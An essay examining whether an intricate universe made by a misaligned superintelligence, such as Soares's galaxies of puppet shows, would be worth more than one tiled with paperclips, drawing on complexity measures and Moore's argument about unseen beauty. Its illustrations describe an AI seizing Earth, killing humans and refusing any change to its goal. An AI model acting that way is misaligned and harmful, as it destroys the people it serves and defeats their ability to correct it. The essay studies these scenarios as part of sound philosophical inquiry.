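# Would a complex universe made by a misaligned AI be worth more than a monotonous one?

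## What is the disagreement about?

Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence expect that a badly made AI would waste the universe as well as kill humanity. In the standard illustration, an AI far more capable than people takes control of the Earth, spreads through space and turns whatever it reaches into copies of one worthless object. A common reply is that any real AI would have many drives, some of them very odd, and would build something intricate and full of novelty. According to this reply, an intricate universe must be worth something even with no human left to see it. The reply combines a guess about what such an AI would build with a judgement about what intricacy is worth when it serves no goal like ours, and people often argue about it without separating the two.

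The machine in the illustration is a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skill. A misaligned superintelligence has goals that differ from those its makers intended. This can happen without anyone wishing for harm. The makers may have written down the wrong goal, or they may have aimed for a good one but built a machine that learned a different one.

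An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls terminal goals "final" and argues that a mind could have nearly any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. This thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which are likely. He also argues that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, because matter and energy are useful for almost anything.

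Intrinsic value is the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from its usefulness. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and personal decisions, suggests testing for it by asking whether a person would want more of the thing even if it caused no other good thing to happen. Cash fails this test because nobody would care for it if it bought nothing. The test shows what a person values, which may differ from what has intrinsic value. Likewise, an AI may have something as its terminal goal even if that thing has no intrinsic value.

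### Paperclips and squiggles

The worthless object is traditionally a paperclip. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the machine's score as the number of seconds each paperclip lasts, added up over all the paperclips in the lifetime of the universe. The machine always takes the action that it expects to yield the highest total. The trillionth paperclip counts for as much as the first, so making another one always raises the score. The machine also wouldn't change its goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it has now, and a machine that no longer wanted paperclips would make fewer of them.

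Filling space with copies in this way is usually called "tiling." The copies would probably be tiny. Suppose a goal awards one point per object. If the machine has total resources R and each object uses c of them, it scores R/c. Once it has seized everything within reach, it can raise the score only by lowering c, so it would make each object as small as it can be while still counting as one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, makes this argument and points out that people similarly prefer to pay a dollar for a cookie rather than a hundred thousand dollars.

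Yudkowsky now prefers "squiggle" to "paperclip". Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon explain in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* that many readers took the paperclip story to be about an AI foolishly told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky says he had a different failure in mind, in which people give the AI a sensible goal but its internal processes settle on something that looks arbitrary from outside, such as a molecule of a certain shape.

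Arbital defines a paperclip, in its technical sense, as a configuration of matter that we would see as worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". Yudkowsky's *Cosmopolitan value* describes this perspective as accepting in advance that other creatures may have valuable lives even where we do not find those lives easy to understand. Even an elaborate paperclip is therefore worthless by definition, and the disagreement is about whether the things an AI builds would be paperclips in this sense.

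### Complicated squiggles

In a 2009 essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote that a universe without human values would be "Not strange and alien and wonderful" but simply tiled with paperclips. Read as a forecast, this invites the objection that a machine might make something less dull than paperclips. It might fill the galaxies with music, for example, which would be far easier to admire.

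He does not assume it with much confidence. In a later online discussion, he said that his argument doesn't depend on squiggles being small and simple, and that they could be bigger and more complicated, like giant mechanical clocks. He said it does depend on the claim that nickel squiggles the size of a solar system would be worth no more than tiny ones, even to someone with a very broad idea of value.

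When pressed for a number in the same discussion, Yudkowsky gave odds of about 1 to 3, or a 1 in 4 chance, that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles. He admitted that he had never considered the question before that day, and said the odds did not sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. Two orders of magnitude either way would put the chance anywhere from about 0.3% to about 97%. The estimate is best read as an admission, from the man most associated with the best-known picture of AI catastrophe, that it is probably not what would happen.

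He also conceded that an AI's goals could become far more complicated than human ones. He thought the most likely route was gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers step by step to improve its performance. It might create preferences much faster than natural selection did in our ancestors, and some of them might survive the AI's later reflection on what it wants, though he thought this second step was much less likely. Alternatively, detailed noise might enter the AI's first attempt at such reflection and become permanent.

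There is still an argument for expecting simple goals. Intelligence seems to involve compression, which replaces many particulars with a few general patterns. If a mind stores its goals much as it stores its beliefs, growing smarter might simplify its goals too. A machine can score some of the simplest goals by checking each small region of space separately and adding up the results, and making squiggles fits that description very well. The weak step in this argument is from beliefs to goals. A better way of storing a goal ought to preserve it, just as a compressed photograph still shows the same face. A dog also appears to have more complicated aims than a microbe, despite being more intelligent. It therefore remains uncertain whether a misaligned AI would have simple goals.

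Yudkowsky and Nate Soares kept their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fairly neutral on this question. In a passage that Arc Magazine quotes, they predict that what AIs really want will be "weird and surprising" and bear little resemblance to anything nice. The hopeful side also expects weirdness and surprise.

Yudkowsky has sometimes denied that any of the dispute is about value. In *Cosmopolitan value*, he imagines a critic who suspects him of prejudice against machines. He answers that they differ in their predictions, not in how widely they extend moral concern, and that the critic would also be horrified to see what a paperclip maximiser does with the galaxies. This is a fair reply to someone who pictures a civilisation of strange beings enjoying their days. It doesn't answer someone who knows that nobody lives among the giant clocks and still thinks them better than squiggles.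 That person and Yudkowsky agree about the facts, so their disagreement is about value.

### The puppet shows

Soares wrote a parable aimed at this person in 2023. He and Yudkowsky reprinted it, lightly edited, in their book's online supplement on the If Anyone Builds It site, under the heading *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*.

It opens with AI engineers talking while one of them turns up the computing power on a machine that predicts text. The first doubts that the AI will be monomaniacal. A second asks whether humans are any different from the point of view of something that wants only titanium cubes. Humans, this engineer says, would turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilisations and never spare one for cubes, and the cube-lover would see no difference between all those lives. The engineers then retreat to a narrower hope. One of them says it is really implausible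 that the AI's values will be *simple*, and that this is good news for anybody who values complexity and likes to see things achieve complex goals.

At that moment the machine becomes superintelligent. It burns every human for fuel, dismantles the sun and spreads outward at nearly the speed of light, killing the young alien civilisations it meets. With the captured matter it builds galaxies of puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures perform dances that satisfy some abstract drives left over from training. The AI never had feelings, and it has long since had itself taken apart, because keeping an audience is not the most efficient way to get more shows. Yet no two of the puppets' utterances are alike, and they depend chaotically on small details of the surroundings, which makes them complex in the technical sense. Soares ends by asking, with heavy irony, whether this isn't a very happy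 tale.

The parable is perhaps a little too effective, because much of its horror comes from the burning children, who would also have died if the AI had built cubes. To judge what the puppet shows are worth, a reader has to set the killing aside and compare two lifeless universes, one with cubes in it and one with puppets. That comparison is harder to feel strongly about. Some people will find the two equally worthless, and others will faintly prefer the puppets.

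The engineer's hope also combines two values that seem like one, complexity and the achievement of complex goals. Complexity depends on what the universe contains, but achievement also requires something that has the goals. The puppet shows are complex, but it is much less clear whether they achieve anything once the AI has had itself dismantled and only unfeeling probes carry on its work.

Soares used the parable to state his position, not to prove that events would go this way. People on the other side dispute the premise. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), who asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, restated the case for views like Sutton's more sympathetically than Soares had, and in that restatement the sterile outcome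 is a wildly unrealistic premise. Neither man's point depends on complexity being good when nobody is present.

### Four futures

This report distinguishes four possible futures. The tiled future is a universe filled with copies of one simple pattern, such as paperclips, squiggles or titanium cubes, and contains no minds that matter. The mindless intricate future has elaborate and varied structures, but nobody experiences anything. Soares's puppet galaxies belong here, and so do Yudkowsky's clocks if they are elaborate enough. The alien-minded future also has elaborate structures, but conscious minds with drives unlike ours live among them. The flourishing future has varied inhabitants who live full lives and care about one another.

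The inhabitants of a flourishing future need not be human. In *Losing the Future*, also on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares say they hardly care whether our successors in a billion years have two eyes or five. They want the galaxies full of beings who care about one another and have fun, and they doubt that a superintelligence would create such a future. Their best guess is that a machine can steer the universe without being conscious. They put the chance that it would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 percent, a number they say they had to make up.

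In this list, going from the tiled universe to the mindless intricate one adds, in principle, only intricacy. The next step adds minds to experience it, and the last changes what those minds are like and how they treat each other. In practice, it is hard to keep these steps separate. People who try to picture a mindless intricate universe tend to imagine wandering through it, which adds a mind.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that doesn't fit this list, in which galaxies are covered with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each at maximum pleasure forever. They say this would probably be a tragedy compared with the more varied happiness that could have existed. The case is useful because this universe is as monotonous as the paperclips but full of conscious experience, the opposite of the puppet shows, which have variety without consciousness.

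### Three claims about complexity

When somebody says that an intricate AI-made universe would "at least be complex", they might mean any of these:

1. Complexity is good in itself.
2. Complexity is good only as part of something else, such as a life.
3. Complexity is at most a sign that something good may be present.

Two comparisons can distinguish them. The first is between the puppets and the cubes, where neither universe has anyone in it. The second is between the tiny happy brains and lives that are equally pleasant but more varied, to see whether the variety would be an improvement.

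| Claim | Are the puppets better than the cubes? | Does variety improve lives that are already happy? |
|---|---|---|
| Good in itself | Yes | Yes |
| Good as part of a life | No | Yes |
| At most a sign | No, once we know nobody is there | Only if something else good comes with it |

Only the first claim implies that the puppet galaxies, as Soares describes them, have value. It is open to objections about what "complex" means, since random noise is extremely complex by some technical measures, and few people want a universe of noise. Philosophers have also long argued over whether beauty has any value if nobody ever sees it, which bears directly on this claim.

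Yudkowsky and Soares seem to hold the second. They count a preference against boredom and monotony among the human values that a pleasure-tiled universe would leave out, and Multicore and colleagues likewise list variety, along with life and love, among the things people want for their own sake. So the pessimists are less hostile to novelty than their examples of clocks and cubes suggest, but they want it to be part of somebody's life. How much value this view allows an AI's creations depends on whether that life has to be conscious. If it does, the arguments about whether value needs experience are decisive. If it's enough that a goal is fulfilled, however alien the goal and whether or not anybody feels satisfied, then even the puppet shows might have value.

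The third claim explains why the hopeful reply is so natural. On Earth, many of the most intricate things, from coral reefs to cathedrals, come from living creatures, and an explorer who found something like a cathedral on a distant planet would be right to get excited. But snowflakes are intricate too, so the inference is only as good as our knowledge of what usually makes such things. A superintelligence might produce endless variety as a by-product of drives that have nothing to do with delight, as in the parable, or it might prize novelty in something like the way people do. According to *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page on the If Anyone Builds It site, the belief that AIs would inevitably value novelty and variety is one form of a very common argument for rushing ahead. How good a sign complexity is therefore depends on whether a superintelligence would want novelty for its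 own sake, and on what a machine rewarded for curiosity would build.

A person can accept the first claim, that intricacy is good in itself, and still be pessimistic because they think it is a very small good. On that view, the puppet galaxies are slightly better than the cubes but have almost none of the value that the same matter could have supported. Even an AI whose goals were close to human ones might lose most of that value if the rest depended on the few things its goals left out.

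## What does it mean to call a universe complex?

Anyone who thinks complexity is good in itself has to say what complexity is. The best-known mathematical definition gives its highest score to random noise, and researchers have since proposed definitions that exclude noise. They designed these for computer science and physics, not as theories of value, but the definitions help show how many different things a person might admire in a "complex" universe.

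The definitions apply to strings of symbols, so we first have to describe a galaxy as a string. We could divide it into tiny cells and write down, in a fixed order, what each cell holds at one moment. A measure of complexity then assigns a number to the resulting very long string of ones and zeros.

### Why noise scores highest

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Compare these strings of 32 digits:

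- 01010101010101010101010101010101
- 00100100001111110110101010001000
- 11010001101110100100010111001011

The top string is "01" written sixteen times. The middle one is the first binary digits of pi after the point, though it looks random. The bottom one is a jumble that could have come from flipping a coin.

At this length the strings differ little in complexity, because a program for any of them would be about as long as the string. But if each went on for a million digits, a one-line program could print "01" half a million times, and a slightly longer one could calculate the first million digits of pi. If the jumble really came from coin flips, its program would almost certainly have to contain the whole string. The choice of programming language hardly matters. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) points out that switching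 languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string is.

Most strings are like the jumble. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2^(n−9) programs with n−10 digits or fewer. So fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten digits shorter than itself.

No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly. People often estimate it by compressing a file with a program such as gzip and measuring the size of the result. This can only overestimate the true value, sometimes by a lot. Gzip would shrink the top string because it repeats, but it doesn't recognize the digits of pi, so it would compress a file of them about as little as a file of random digits.

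In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson writes that Andrei Kolmogorov himself saw that a random string is uninteresting despite having nearly the highest possible complexity, because "it's random" tells us almost everything we would want to know about it.

### Depth, sophistication and effective complexity

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures, roughly, how long a string's shortest program takes to run, rather than how long the program is. (The exact definition also allows programs slightly longer than the shortest, so that a trivial change in length doesn't drastically change the result.) The shortest program for "01" repeated finishes almost as fast as it can print, and so does the one for a random string, which simply contains the string. A deep string has a short program that must run for a very long time. Bennett meant depth to reflect how much computation probably went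 into making an object.

Aaronson and colleagues object that short, fast programs can also produce patterns that people find very intricate. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules about which squares on a grid live or die soon generate elaborate moving shapes. If somebody admires this kind of complexity, depth may not measure it.

Sophistication, another of Kolmogorov's ideas, separates a description into a pattern and leftover noise, and measures only the pattern. For a photograph of a beach, the pattern could be the shape of the dunes and the general texture of the sand, and the noise could be the position of each grain. Formally, the sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest program that lists a set S of strings in which x is a typical member. "Typical" means that there is no way to pick x out of S using a description much shorter than log₂|S| bits, where |S|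 is the number of strings in S. A very regular string has low sophistication because a short program can list the set containing only that string. A random string also has low sophistication because it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length, which a short program can list too.

Sophistication seems to be the measure we wanted, but it is almost always low for states produced by simple rules, however intricate they look. Suppose a simple rule, with some chance in it, runs from a simple starting point for t steps. A short program can list every state the rule might have reached by then, and the actual state will almost always be typical of that list. Its sophistication is therefore at most about log(t) plus a constant. Mathematicians have proved that highly sophisticated strings exist, but the only known way to produce one is an exotic logical construction.

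Aaronson proposes revising the measure to limit computing time. The program that describes the set has to run quickly, and so does any program that picks x out of it. This rules out descriptions such as "simulate everything from the beginning", which take too long to run. He conjectures that the revised measure would be low for both order and noise and high for structure in between, but he knows of no efficient way to calculate it.

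The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd approached the same problem with a measure they called effective complexity. *Measuring complexity* (2019) explains it as the Kolmogorov complexity of the ensemble to which a string typically belongs. An ensemble is a collection of possible strings, each with a probability. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) defines the "total information" of an ensemble E as K(E) + H(E), where K(E) is the length of its shortest description and H(E) is its entropy, the average number of bits still needed to specify one member. A good ensemble has a total close to the Kolmogorov complexity of the string. Effective complexity counts only K(E), the part that describes regularities.

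Effective complexity is very close to sophistication. *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010) attributes the difference mainly to the kind of model each one allows. Effective complexity also has the same problem. Gell-Mann and Lloyd noticed that without further conditions "every entity would come out simple". They therefore require the ensemble to share certain regularities with the object, and somebody has to choose which ones. *Measuring complexity* notes that they openly called the measure subjective for this reason.

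With sensible choices, though, it fits ordinary judgement well. According to *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019), things that come from an easily specified process are simple, whether the process is deterministic or wholly random. Complex things need both rules and many historical accidents. For example, a community may have settled on its word for water by accident, but the word then appears in millions of conversations, so a description of the language's regularities has to include it.

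### Cream in coffee

The best-known attempt to measure this sort of complexity in a physical system uses the example of cream mixing into coffee. Carroll had asked why physical systems seem to become more interesting for a while and then less so, although their entropy, or disorder, only increases. A layer of cream on black coffee is easy to describe, and so is the uniform brown liquid at the end, but the swirls in between are harder to describe. The universe seems to follow the same course, from smooth hot plasma through stars and galaxies to a thin, even scattering of particles about 10^100 years from now.

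Aaronson and colleagues simulated the cup as a square grid, with cream particles in the top half and coffee particles in the bottom half. In one version, the computer repeatedly picks two neighbouring particles of different kinds and swaps them. In the other, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and each moves at random, independently of the others.

They estimated entropy by compressing the whole grid with gzip. To estimate "apparent complexity", they blurred the grid by replacing each cell with the average of a small square around it. They then sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed, and compressed the result. The blur removes the positions of individual particles and leaves any large shapes.

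Entropy kept rising in both versions, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. Doubling the side of the grid roughly quadrupled the maximum entropy but only doubled the maximum complexity.

They suspected that some of the peak was spurious. Tiny fluctuations can push cells back and forth across the boundary between "cream" and "mixed", and the resulting ragged edge makes the gzip file larger. So they used seven shades instead of three and let a cell shift by one shade if that made it match most of its row. The peak disappeared for the independently wandering particles, and they proved that apparent complexity in that version always stays very low. A peak remained for the swapping particles, and they reported it as evidence of real complexity.

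Within days of publication, the mathematician Brent Werness found a serious error in the paper. In a blog post also titled *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson explained that an earlier theorem about swapping particles rules out high apparent complexity in that version too. The remaining peak probably came from the same ragged edge. He took responsibility for missing the error and argued that the general idea and the way of measuring it survive, and that the problem was a bad choice of example. That seems fair, but the simulation did not demonstrate the rise and fall in coffee, which remains a plausible conjecture. Some later work still presents the coffee result as a rise and fall, including *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026).

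The same paper describes a more promising example, a grid of tiny magnets at different temperatures. The magnets line up when cold and point at random when hot, and blurring the random arrangement gives a uniform grey. Near one critical temperature, they form patches of every size, which are still visible after blurring. Aaronson thought a picture of this state almost certainly had high apparent complexity, although he added that looking at it didn't prove this.

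The failed example is useful for thinking about AI-made universes because it shows that random jostling doesn't produce much structure by itself. Carroll photographed cream swirling in a cup, but he admitted in the comments on Aaronson's earlier post that he had poked it with a spoon and that an isolated cup would probably mix quite evenly.

### Four galaxies

Suppose four galaxies contain the same amount of matter. One holds identical cubes in neat rows, another holds debris scattered at random, a third holds an archive of the digits of pi, and a fourth is full of living civilisations. None of the studies above considers these cases, but their definitions are clear enough to estimate how each galaxy would score.

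| Galaxy | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Sophistication, with unlimited computing time | Effective complexity | Apparent complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical cubes | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Random debris | Highest | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Digits of pi | Low | Slightly higher | Low | Low | Low |
| Living civilisations | High | High | Low | High, with suitable regularities | High, at a suitable scale |

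Kolmogorov complexity is higher for the debris and the civilisations than for the cubes and the pi archive. But it is highest for the debris, so anyone who wanted to maximise it should turn the civilisations into debris.

Bennett's depth does better, because the shortest program for the civilisations presumably has to compute their long history. But pi is rather shallow in this sense, barely deeper than the cubes, because good methods can calculate n digits of it in only a little more time than it takes to write them down.

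Surprisingly, sophistication doesn't separate any of the four. If the laws of physics and the early universe have short descriptions, a short program can list all the galaxies that might have arisen by now, including the inhabited one. The program also needs a stopping time. The universe is about 10^61 Planck times old (a Planck time is the tiny natural unit of time in physics), and a number that large takes only about 200 binary digits to write down. If civilisations are rare, the program may need some extra bits, but far fewer than the length of an encyclopedia would suggest. Aaronson's limit on computing time would probably let civilisations count as sophisticated, because no fast program could rerun their history.

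Effective complexity and apparent complexity both single out the civilisations only if an observer makes certain choices. For effective complexity, the observer has to count things like languages and street plans as regularities. For apparent complexity, the observer has to choose how much to blur, and if each blurred cell were a light year across, every city would vanish. Aaronson and colleagues reply that such choices are less arbitrary than they seem, since matter interacts with what is near it and large features are easier to see than small ones. This is a good reason to average over neighbouring cells, but it isn't a reason to think cities are the right size to look at.

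### A deep but pointless computation

A galaxy-sized machine could follow a simple, fixed rule for as many steps as it would take to simulate the civilisations' history. If the calculation has no shortcut, its final state is as deep as the civilisations are, so depth can't distinguish them from the machine, even if the calculation has no purpose.

A machine that runs a simple rule for many steps can reach a state with low Kolmogorov complexity, since the rule and the number of steps describe the state completely. The state's effective complexity can be low for the same reason. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) treats this as a defect, because a highly organised object may get a low score when its organisation comes from a long computation. *Defining Pathway Assembly and Exploring its Applications* (2018) quotes a theorem relating effective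 complexity to logical depth, which is roughly the time a string's shortest description takes to produce it. A string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must have astronomically large depth, while below the threshold its depth can be arbitrarily small.

So the civilisations seem more complex than the machine, but only because their history contained accidents and the machine's did not. Suppose the machine received a random bit every so often, and each bit affected everything that came later. With enough bits, it would still be pointless, but it could match the civilisations' Kolmogorov complexity and effective complexity as well as their depth.

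A stored record makes the problem plainer. Suppose a vault the size of a galaxy, with nobody living in it, holds a complete description of the civilisations, enciphered with a short key. A short program can convert between the plain and enciphered descriptions, so the two have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, depth and sophistication. Their effective complexity is also nearly the same if the observer knows the cipher. Apparent complexity may drop, because well-enciphered text looks like noise, but enciphering a shopping list would lower it just as much.

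Perhaps a measure of complexity should depend on how things change rather than on a single snapshot. Aaronson and colleagues discuss one such measure, light-cone complexity, which Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger proposed. At each place and time, it measures how many bits of information the past contains about the future. It should be low both when nothing varies and when everything is random from one moment to the next. But in a system that hardly changes, the past predicts the future very well for an uninteresting reason, so even well-mixed coffee scores high if only one particle moves at a time, and the vault, which never changes, would score very high.

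None of the measures, then, reliably separates the civilisations from something equally elaborate but pointless, because they describe how hard a thing is to specify or make, not whether it has a point.

### Puppets that never repeat themselves

In Soares's parable on If Anyone Builds It, what the puppets say depends chaotically on their surroundings, so a tiny change nearby can completely alter a puppet's words. A program would need a very detailed description of those surroundings to predict them. If the details are random, the transcript of the shows has high Kolmogorov complexity for the same reason the debris does. The transcript of a puppet reading out a string of coin flips would also have high Kolmogorov complexity.

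To measure the effective complexity of the shows, an observer could describe the general rule that turns surroundings into speech and treat each utterance as a typical product of it. The rule might be long if the AI's drives were messy enough, but once it has been described, another galaxy of puppets adds almost nothing to the effective complexity, even though it doubles the Kolmogorov complexity of the transcript. The shows may not be deep either, if a puppet can work out its next line quickly.

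In Soares's example, no two utterances are alike, but that is variety, not complexity. A single thing can be complex, whereas variety depends on how the members of a collection differ. A billion copies of a great novel are complex without being varied. A billion cubes with different serial numbers are varied in that no two match, but a program can produce them all by counting. A better test of variety is how much shorter a description of the whole collection is than separate descriptions of its members. Two identical books take barely more bits to describe together than one does alone, while two unrelated books take about as many as describing each separately.

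Novelty also depends on what came before, or on the observer. The next digit of pi is new to someone who has seen only the earlier ones, unless they know how to calculate it. A screen of static constantly changes but soon becomes familiar, so some researchers define novelty by compression progress, the number of bits an observer saves by learning a better way to describe data it has already seen. A universe could therefore be complex and varied without being novel to any mind able to learn its rule.

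### Complicated goals and complicated worlds

Complicated values don't necessarily produce a complicated universe, though the hopeful engineers in the parable expect an AI to have such values and seem to assume that its universe will be complicated too. Simple criteria can also produce complicated results. The goal of winning at Go takes a few lines to state, but pursuing it leads to games that people study for a lifetime. Natural selection has no goal, but it favours whatever leaves more descendants, and this led to peacocks and rainforests.

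A complicated goal can also produce a monotonous universe. Suppose an AI wants copies of one object that takes a billion bits to specify, because every atom has to be in the right place. Its goal is very complicated. But if it makes 10^50 copies in neat rows, describing how many there are takes fewer than 170 extra bits, so the universe is about as complicated as a single copy. Even if an AI's goals became more complicated than ours, as Yudkowsky concedes they might, we could infer little about how varied its universe would be.

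The complexity of a universe is easily confused with the complexity of value, one of the best-known ideas in AI alignment. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky claims that an AI would need goals containing a large amount of data if it had to do the right thing without looking at humans any further. "Complexity" here means the description length, in Kolmogorov's sense, of the goal. Wei Dai warned against the confusion in the title of a 2010 post, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*.

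Part of Yudkowsky's evidence is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many people value for their own sake, including knowledge, love, freedom and beauty. The items don't seem to reduce to one another. Somebody who wanted only to make people happy might give them a little more freedom, because freedom often makes people happier. With enough power, the same person wouldn't need freedom to make people happy, and would end up with something like the galaxies of tiny happy brains. If freedom matters apart from happiness, a description of what we value has to mention it separately. Frankena's list also includes "adventure and novelty", but only as one item among dozens.

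Yudkowsky adds a version of the counting argument. He argues that because most long strings have no short description, we should expect attempts to reduce value to one principle to fail. This argument is weaker than it looks because it applies to strings chosen at random, while human values came from evolution and culture, which may have left a good deal of pattern in them.

Another objection is that if simple physical laws produced human beings, a short program could in principle produce human values by simulating those laws. Dmytry, in *Complexity based moral values*, an online discussion, argues that even if only one simulated society in a trillion had morals we would recognise, specifying the right one would add just 40 bits to the program. Yudkowsky considers a similar small program, which reruns whole evolutionary histories until it finds a species like ours. He rules it out because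 it would need unrealistic computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. His thesis therefore concerns descriptions that somebody could use in practice. In the strict Kolmogorov sense, human values might be fairly simple but very deep.

Dmytry thinks people value complexity, or at least that many moral intuitions follow a rough sense of it. He says happiness that comes through art and a whole human brain seems worth having, while happiness from a wire and a battery is repulsive because it is so banal. He thinks this explains why an exact duplicate of a person seems to add less than a different person would. He doesn't mean Kolmogorov complexity, and he agrees that maximising that would involve heating everyone to the highest possible temperature.

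Another participant in the discussion asked Dmytry whether he would take a pill that made his happiness depend on an arbitrary formula, unrelated to what it depends on now and far more complicated. Dmytry replied that cracking a hard formula could be a respectable way to spend a life. If so, the value seems to lie in cracking it. Few people would take the pill just because the formula was long. Another commenter suggested that this is because humans value things that happen to be complex, and the complexity is a result of what they value, not the reason they value it.

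## Is complexity good in itself when nobody is there?

Formal measures of complexity cannot show whether it is worth anything, but several philosophers have argued that something close to it is good in itself. They usually call it beauty, richness or organic unity, and most of them exclude random noise by requiring that a thing's parts fit together. If they are right, a universe of elaborate structures could have some value even with nobody in it.

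### Moore's two worlds

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, thought nothing was good except in relation to some mind. In *The Methods of Ethics* he wrote that, although we call landscapes good because they are beautiful, nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. He thought people who call beauty objective usually mean only that one standard of beauty holds for all minds.

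In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore wrote that he thought it rational to aim at producing beauty even if no human could ever see it. He asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, "simply one heap of filth". They were to suppose that no human had ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. He added that if we could achieve nothing better, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful.

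He conceded that nobody is likely to face this choice, and that in practice we should always put greater goods ahead of beauty when we can achieve them. He also agreed that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it. But if that world's mere existence adds any value, beauty is worth having for itself and not only as a means to enjoyment.

Moore's dissent is a good answer to Sidgwick's "no one", since a single honest dissenter refutes a claim about what everybody thinks. But it doesn't show that Moore is right. Both men appealed to what people would judge once they saw the alternatives clearly, and they reported different results.

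Moore's worlds also differ in beauty rather than complexity, and a heap of filth can be extremely complex. In *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston notes that a handful of humus (decayed plant and animal matter) may contain ten billion organisms and trillions of bits of information. Moore's heap contains everything that disgusts us, so it is presumably quite varied too. Somebody who cared only about complexity might well prefer it to the mountains, so readers who side with Moore are probably responding to something other than complexity.

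### A planet that nobody will visit

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses a similar test in *Philosophy, Doubt, and Value* (2021). He imagines a planet on the far side of our galaxy, hidden behind the galactic core so that we will never see it or interact with it, and asks whether we should hope that it is a sterile rock or that it has life. He expects most readers to hope for life, preferably plants and animals as well as bacteria, and better still intelligent creatures capable of love, art, science and philosophy.

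The planet's isolation makes it useless to us, but the best planets on Schwitzgebel's scale are still full of minds. Each step up from the rock adds complexity, and the higher steps also add experience and friendship, so we can't tell from a preference for the top over the bottom which of these matters. A better test for our purposes would compare a sterile rock with a planet of bacteria, or with one covered in giant clocks. Many people would be curious about the clocks, but curiosity is a wish to find out about something, and nobody will ever find out about them.

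A reader of the post suggested that it might be better if no sentient life existed, because the worst pain may be far more intense than the greatest pleasure. Schwitzgebel replied that life need not be bad overall even if it contains more bad feeling than good. He evidently values more than feelings. In *Harmonizing with the Dao* (2025), he uses the planet again to illustrate a view on which many kinds of thing have fundamental value, including happiness, knowledge, beauty, human relationships and "even (I'd argue) the existence of stones".

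Counting stones among the things that have value makes it harder to rank an intricate universe above one tiled with titanium cubes. If a stone has value, it's hard to see why a titanium cube has none.

### From a preference to a value

Moore's worlds and Schwitzgebel's planet suggest a general argument for the value of unseen richness:

1. If nobody will ever use or observe either of two worlds, we would still prefer the richer one to exist.
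2. We don't prefer it because we are secretly imagining some use for it or somebody looking at it.
3. If so, its richness must be what makes it better.
4. Richness therefore has intrinsic value, even where nobody is present.

The examples show a preference for beauty and for living creatures, so they support the opening claim less well than they seem to. Beauty and living creatures may have richness in common, but that needs a separate argument.

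The claim about imagined observers is more doubtful. Moore's beautiful world includes a sunset, which is how the sky looks from a particular place on the ground to a creature with eyes. Without a viewer, there is light passing through dust. Readers who picture the scene add a viewer, and may then attribute their own pleasure to the empty world.

Boldt suggests that biodiversity is valuable because it inspires awe. Baum and Owe (2024) object in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* that awe depends on a relation between the diversity and an observer, so it can't be a reason to think the diversity good in itself.

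Moore's defenders can reply that imagining a thing is different from imagining somebody looking at it. I can imagine a tree that no one sees, even though I am the one imagining it. They are right, so we can compare unseen worlds honestly, but it doesn't follow that we usually do. A harder test would give us less to picture. Suppose two lifeless planets look identical from outside, but the rocks on one are full of crystals and the rocks on the other are solid grey. No one will ever break any of them open. Some people will still be glad the crystals exist, though probably not as glad as they were about Moore's mountains.

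Another of Sidgwick's observations could explain why the preference seems to have nothing to do with observers. He wrote that a man may devote himself to producing beautiful things without thinking about the people who will contemplate them. If we get into the habit of caring about beauty directly, we may keep caring about it when a philosopher tells us to imagine that nobody is there to see it.

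Whether we can infer value from preference depends on what "intrinsic value" means. John O'Neill warns in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value* that the term has several senses and that many arguments in environmental ethics confuse them. The thesis *The Theoretical Foundations for an Environmental Ethic (Intrinsic Value)* describes one such confusion, in which theorists who wanted a value other than usefulness assumed that it had to be independent of every possible point of view. But somebody who hopes that the hidden planet has forests can value them for their own sake without believing that forests would matter if no mind had ever existed.

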